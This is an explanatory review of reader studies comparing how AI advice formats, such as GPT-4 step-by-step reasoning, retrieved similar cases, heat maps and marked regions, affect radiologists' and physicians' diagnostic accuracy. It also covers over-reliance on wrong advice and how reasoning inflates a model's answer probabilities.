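Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists had to type a diagnosis without a list of options. The researchers assigned 24 radiologists to work without advice and the rest to receive advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. GPT-4 was already an old model when the experiment ran in late 2025, and the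 researchers left its errors in the advice.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice, in points (95% interval) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

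(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.)

Radiologists given the step-by-step explanation scored 7.2 points higher than those given the short answer, though the interval (0.3 to 14.2) barely excludes zero. Spitzer and colleagues think that visible reasoning helps radiologists detect the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the explanation is compared with the list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists given the explanation followed it about as often as those given the short answer.

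Most of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer seems to come from the cases GPT-4 got right. Radiologists accepted 91% to 94% of correct diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 81% to 90% with the short answer. GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it reasoned, which could account for up to about 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct, so better advice may not fully explain the difference.

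Spitzer and colleagues also compared the formats on cases where all three were equally right or equally wrong. Judging by the percentages and group sizes, there were only eight such cases. Radiologists got 77.6% of them right without advice, 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with the reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The reasoning had no significant advantage on these cases. Because the scores were so high, GPT-4 was probably right in all eight, so this comparison can't show whether reasoning protects against wrong advice.

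GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. On these cases, a radiologist who copied the step-by-step answer every time would have scored 80%. A format can therefore raise accuracy by making doctors more willing to defer to the model, without improving their own judgment.

### Similar cases for skin and lung images

The best-known test of similar images predates vision-language models. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, asked 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists, to sort pigmented skin lesions into seven categories. Each person gave a diagnosis unaided and then another with help. The same neural network provided the help in several forms, including a probability for each category and a set of similar images with known diagnoses.

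The probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, while the similar images brought no improvement. People took an average of 16.5 seconds to answer with the images and 4.6 seconds with the probabilities, and they enlarged fewer of the images as the test went on. With the images, they had to work out a diagnosis from the resemblances instead of reading the network's diagnosis directly. The network was 80.3% accurate on the standard test images, so much of the gain from the probabilities could again have come from people deferring to the network.

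That deference made doctors less accurate when the network's probabilities were misleading. Tschandl and colleagues altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong category. A median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and experts lost accuracy along with beginners. Because the network had originally classified these lesions correctly, unusually hard cases can't explain the loss. The researchers did not run the same test with misleading images, so it is unclear whether similar cases would have reduced accuracy less.

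Similar cases helped much more in *Content-based Image Retrieval by Using Deep Learning for Interstitial Lung Disease Diagnosis* (Choe, Hwang and colleagues, 2022). Eight readers with varying experience diagnosed 80 CT scans of patients with scarring or inflammation of the lungs, choosing among four diseases. Two weeks later they read the scans again with the three most similar scans and their diagnoses. Average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 60.9%, and every reader improved. The readers also agreed with each other more often (kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.47).

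The type of search may explain the difference. Choe and colleagues' software measured the amount and location of each kind of abnormal tissue in a scan, then compared scans by those measurements. This should avoid many of the irrelevant matches that a general image encoder returns, such as X-rays from the same machine. Lung scarring also forms patterns throughout the lung, so doctors have more to compare in similar scans than they would with a small pneumothorax.

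But the readers always had the similar scans on their second reading, so practice could account for part of the 14.8 points. With only four possible diseases, a reader could also have copied whichever diagnosis was most common among the three scans, so the experiment doesn't show whether looking at the scans added anything to knowing their labels.

### Typical images and marked regions

A system can also diagnose the patient first and then retrieve images of that disease. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each read 12 chest X-rays, eight of which the AI had diagnosed correctly. Comparing the patient's X-ray with four confirmed examples of the disease was meant to help the doctor notice if they didn't match. The table shows the physicians' accuracy in per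 cent, and the last column combines the first two in the test's proportions.

| Help | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 24 | 38 |
| AI diagnosis | 64 | 27 | 52 |
| AI diagnosis and heat map | 65 | 25 | 52 |
| AI diagnosis and four example images | 69 | 27 | 55 |

Solomon and colleagues describe 70% as the overall accuracy with example images, but it covers only cases where the AI was right. The examples' advantage over the diagnosis alone is well within the margin of error, and they didn't help physicians catch the AI's mistakes. Wrong advice did no measurable harm in any format, since physicians without help did just as badly on those X-rays. The examples looked most useful when physicians had little confidence in their answer. About 30% of those answers were correct with examples, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone. This evidence is weak because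 such answers were probably few and the physicians rated their confidence after seeing the help.

In a larger 2022 experiment, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw a box around the area that supposedly supported the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found it similar to the X-ray they were reading. Each physician got correct advice on six X-rays and wrong advice on two, chosen at random.

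When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of the X-rays correctly with the box and 85.3% with the typical image. The gap was widest for small or easily missed findings. Unlike the typical image, the box shows where to look on the patient's X-ray. With the box, 64% of physicians reported a rib fracture, compared with 46% with the typical image, but both groups scored 97% for a pneumothorax on the right. Radiologists benefited from the box mainly when the AI reported low confidence, and the other physicians mainly when it reported high confidence.

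When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 23.6% with the box and 26.1% with the typical image, a difference that could easily be chance. The low scores can't be due to harder cases, because the same X-rays came with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. For one X-ray showing a pneumothorax on the left, 144 of 155 physicians made the diagnosis with correct advice, but only 11 of 58 did when the AI suggested pneumonia. No group answered without advice, so it is impossible to tell how much of this gap comes from correct advice helping rather than wrong advice harming.

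The physicians also agreed with the AI more quickly when they saw a box, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they rated the two formats about equally useful, so a hospital can't tell which format its doctors rely on more just by asking them.

### How a fluent explanation can support a wrong answer

A written explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an X-ray shows a hazy area at the bottom of the left lung because part of the lung has collapsed, but the AI diagnoses pneumonia and gives the haze as evidence. A doctor who confirms that the haze is there may take this as confirmation of pneumonia, although the haze fits both diagnoses. Asking what else could cause the haze would have helped, but an explanation that argues for one diagnosis doesn't prompt the doctor to ask.

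In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 diagnoses suggested by an AI, of which 70% were correct, with no explanation, a heat map, a short text, or both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. When the diagnosis was wrong but the explanation was mostly correct, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI if they had the text than if they had no explanation.

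Across all the AI's wrong diagnoses, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with a heat map and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. A heat map that highlights an irrelevant part of the lung is an obvious warning, which may be why it offset the effect of the text. Participants with text were also more willing to accept correct diagnoses, so their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants with the other formats.

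Participants liked the text best. They also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same classifier made all the diagnoses. Fluent medical language may seem more credible than a blurry coloured patch because it resembles a colleague's report. Readers may also trust text more when it agrees with their own views, but this effect is probably small. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted an AI more when its reasons overlapped with theirs, but the correlation was only 0.087.

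Kayser and colleagues' result seems to conflict with that of Spitzer and colleagues, who found that reasoning text did not make radiologists follow more wrong answers than a short answer did. Expertise may be one reason, since radiologists are better able to think of a competing diagnosis. The texts also differed. Kayser and colleagues' model chose the diagnosis first and then wrote a brief justification in the style of a radiology report, while GPT-4 wrote a longer argument that gave readers more steps to question. The conflict could also be due to chance, because Spitzer and colleagues' experiment included only four wrong step-by-step answers.

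### Reasoning and the model's confidence

Doctors might be able to resist a persuasive explanation if the software also showed them how likely the diagnosis was to be wrong. Reasoning can make one common estimate of this unreliable, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Once a trace contains "so this is a pneumothorax", the model will give "pneumothorax" a probability close to 100%. That number mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the trace, so it is weak evidence that the trace is right about the X-ray.

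In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this in four open vision-language models, using general rather than medical images and questions. They scored each measure of confidence by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's scores on mathematics questions with figures and on photographs of pet breeds.

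| Measure of confidence | Mathematics, direct answer | Mathematics, with reasoning | Pets, direct answer | Pets, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| The model's verdict when asked if its answer is right | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Agreement among ten attempts | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

Reasoning raised the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong, but did not systematically raise the confidence it reported when asked. To test the cause, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning traces for a set of general-knowledge questions. The ranking score for word probabilities rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost matching the 0.50 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21.

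Welch and colleagues recommend agreement among repeated attempts, which improved with reasoning on three of their four question sets. On the fourth, pet photographs, all three measures got worse. Diagnosing a skin lesion is arguably more like naming a breed from a photograph than solving a mathematics problem, so a developer would need to test the method on medical images before relying on it. Ten attempts also require about ten times as much computing, although a server can run them in parallel.

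Inflated probabilities would matter most in software that displays them. Participants in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment were more likely to switch to the network's diagnosis when the network gave it a much higher probability than it gave theirs. A model that reports 99% after almost every reasoning trace would push doctors to switch just as strongly when it is wrong as when it is right.

### What a doctor can check, and how long it takes

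The times below can be compared only within the same experiment, because the tasks differed between experiments and some researchers timed the whole case while others timed only the part with the advice.

| Experiment | Help | What the doctor can check | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tschandl and colleagues | Probabilities | Nothing in the image | 4.6 s |
| Tschandl and colleagues | Similar images with diagnoses | Whether the lesions really look alike | 16.5 s |
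| 220 physicians, 2022 | Box on the X-ray | Whether the marked area is abnormal | 19 s |
| 220 physicians, 2022 | Typical X-ray of the disease | Whether the two X-rays match | 23 s |
| Kayser and colleagues | No explanation | Only the X-ray itself | 36.0 s |
| Kayser and colleagues | Heat map | Whether the highlighted area is relevant | 39.6 s |
| Kayser and colleagues | Short text | Whether each statement is true and favours this diagnosis | 42.8 s |

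The short text added only about seven seconds, which is hardly enough time to read it and compare each statement carefully with the X-ray. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words and its short answers 63. At 240 words a minute, the explanations would take about 47 seconds to read and the short answers about 16. A reasoning trace therefore takes up the doctor's time as well as delaying the answer, and the trace of a model in thinking mode can be many times longer.

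Similar cases require less reading than reasoning text, and the doctor knows that their images and diagnoses are real, whereas the software can invent findings in its reasoning. The doctor still has to judge whether the resemblance has anything to do with the disease. A radiologist may notice that all the retrieved patients were X-rayed in bed, but can't see the relevant cases that the search missed.

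Text can expose errors of logic that images can't. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists who used an AI to judge how far a cancer had spread. One type of explanation let them catch errors about individual lesions, but not errors in how the AI combined the lesions into a stage. They most trusted the type that most resembled clinical reasoning, which gave more depth but took more mental effort.

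No published reader study appears to have directly compared reasoning text with retrieved cases. The closest is probably *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), in which some doctors used a search engine and others used a language model to help diagnose difficult written cases. But ordinary search is a poor substitute for a set of matched scans, and the language model's help was not limited to a reasoning trace. A direct test would give doctors the same scans and the same AI diagnoses, with wrong ones assigned at random, and vary only whether a diagnosis came alone, with reasoning, with similar cases or with both. It would also need to record how long the doctors took.
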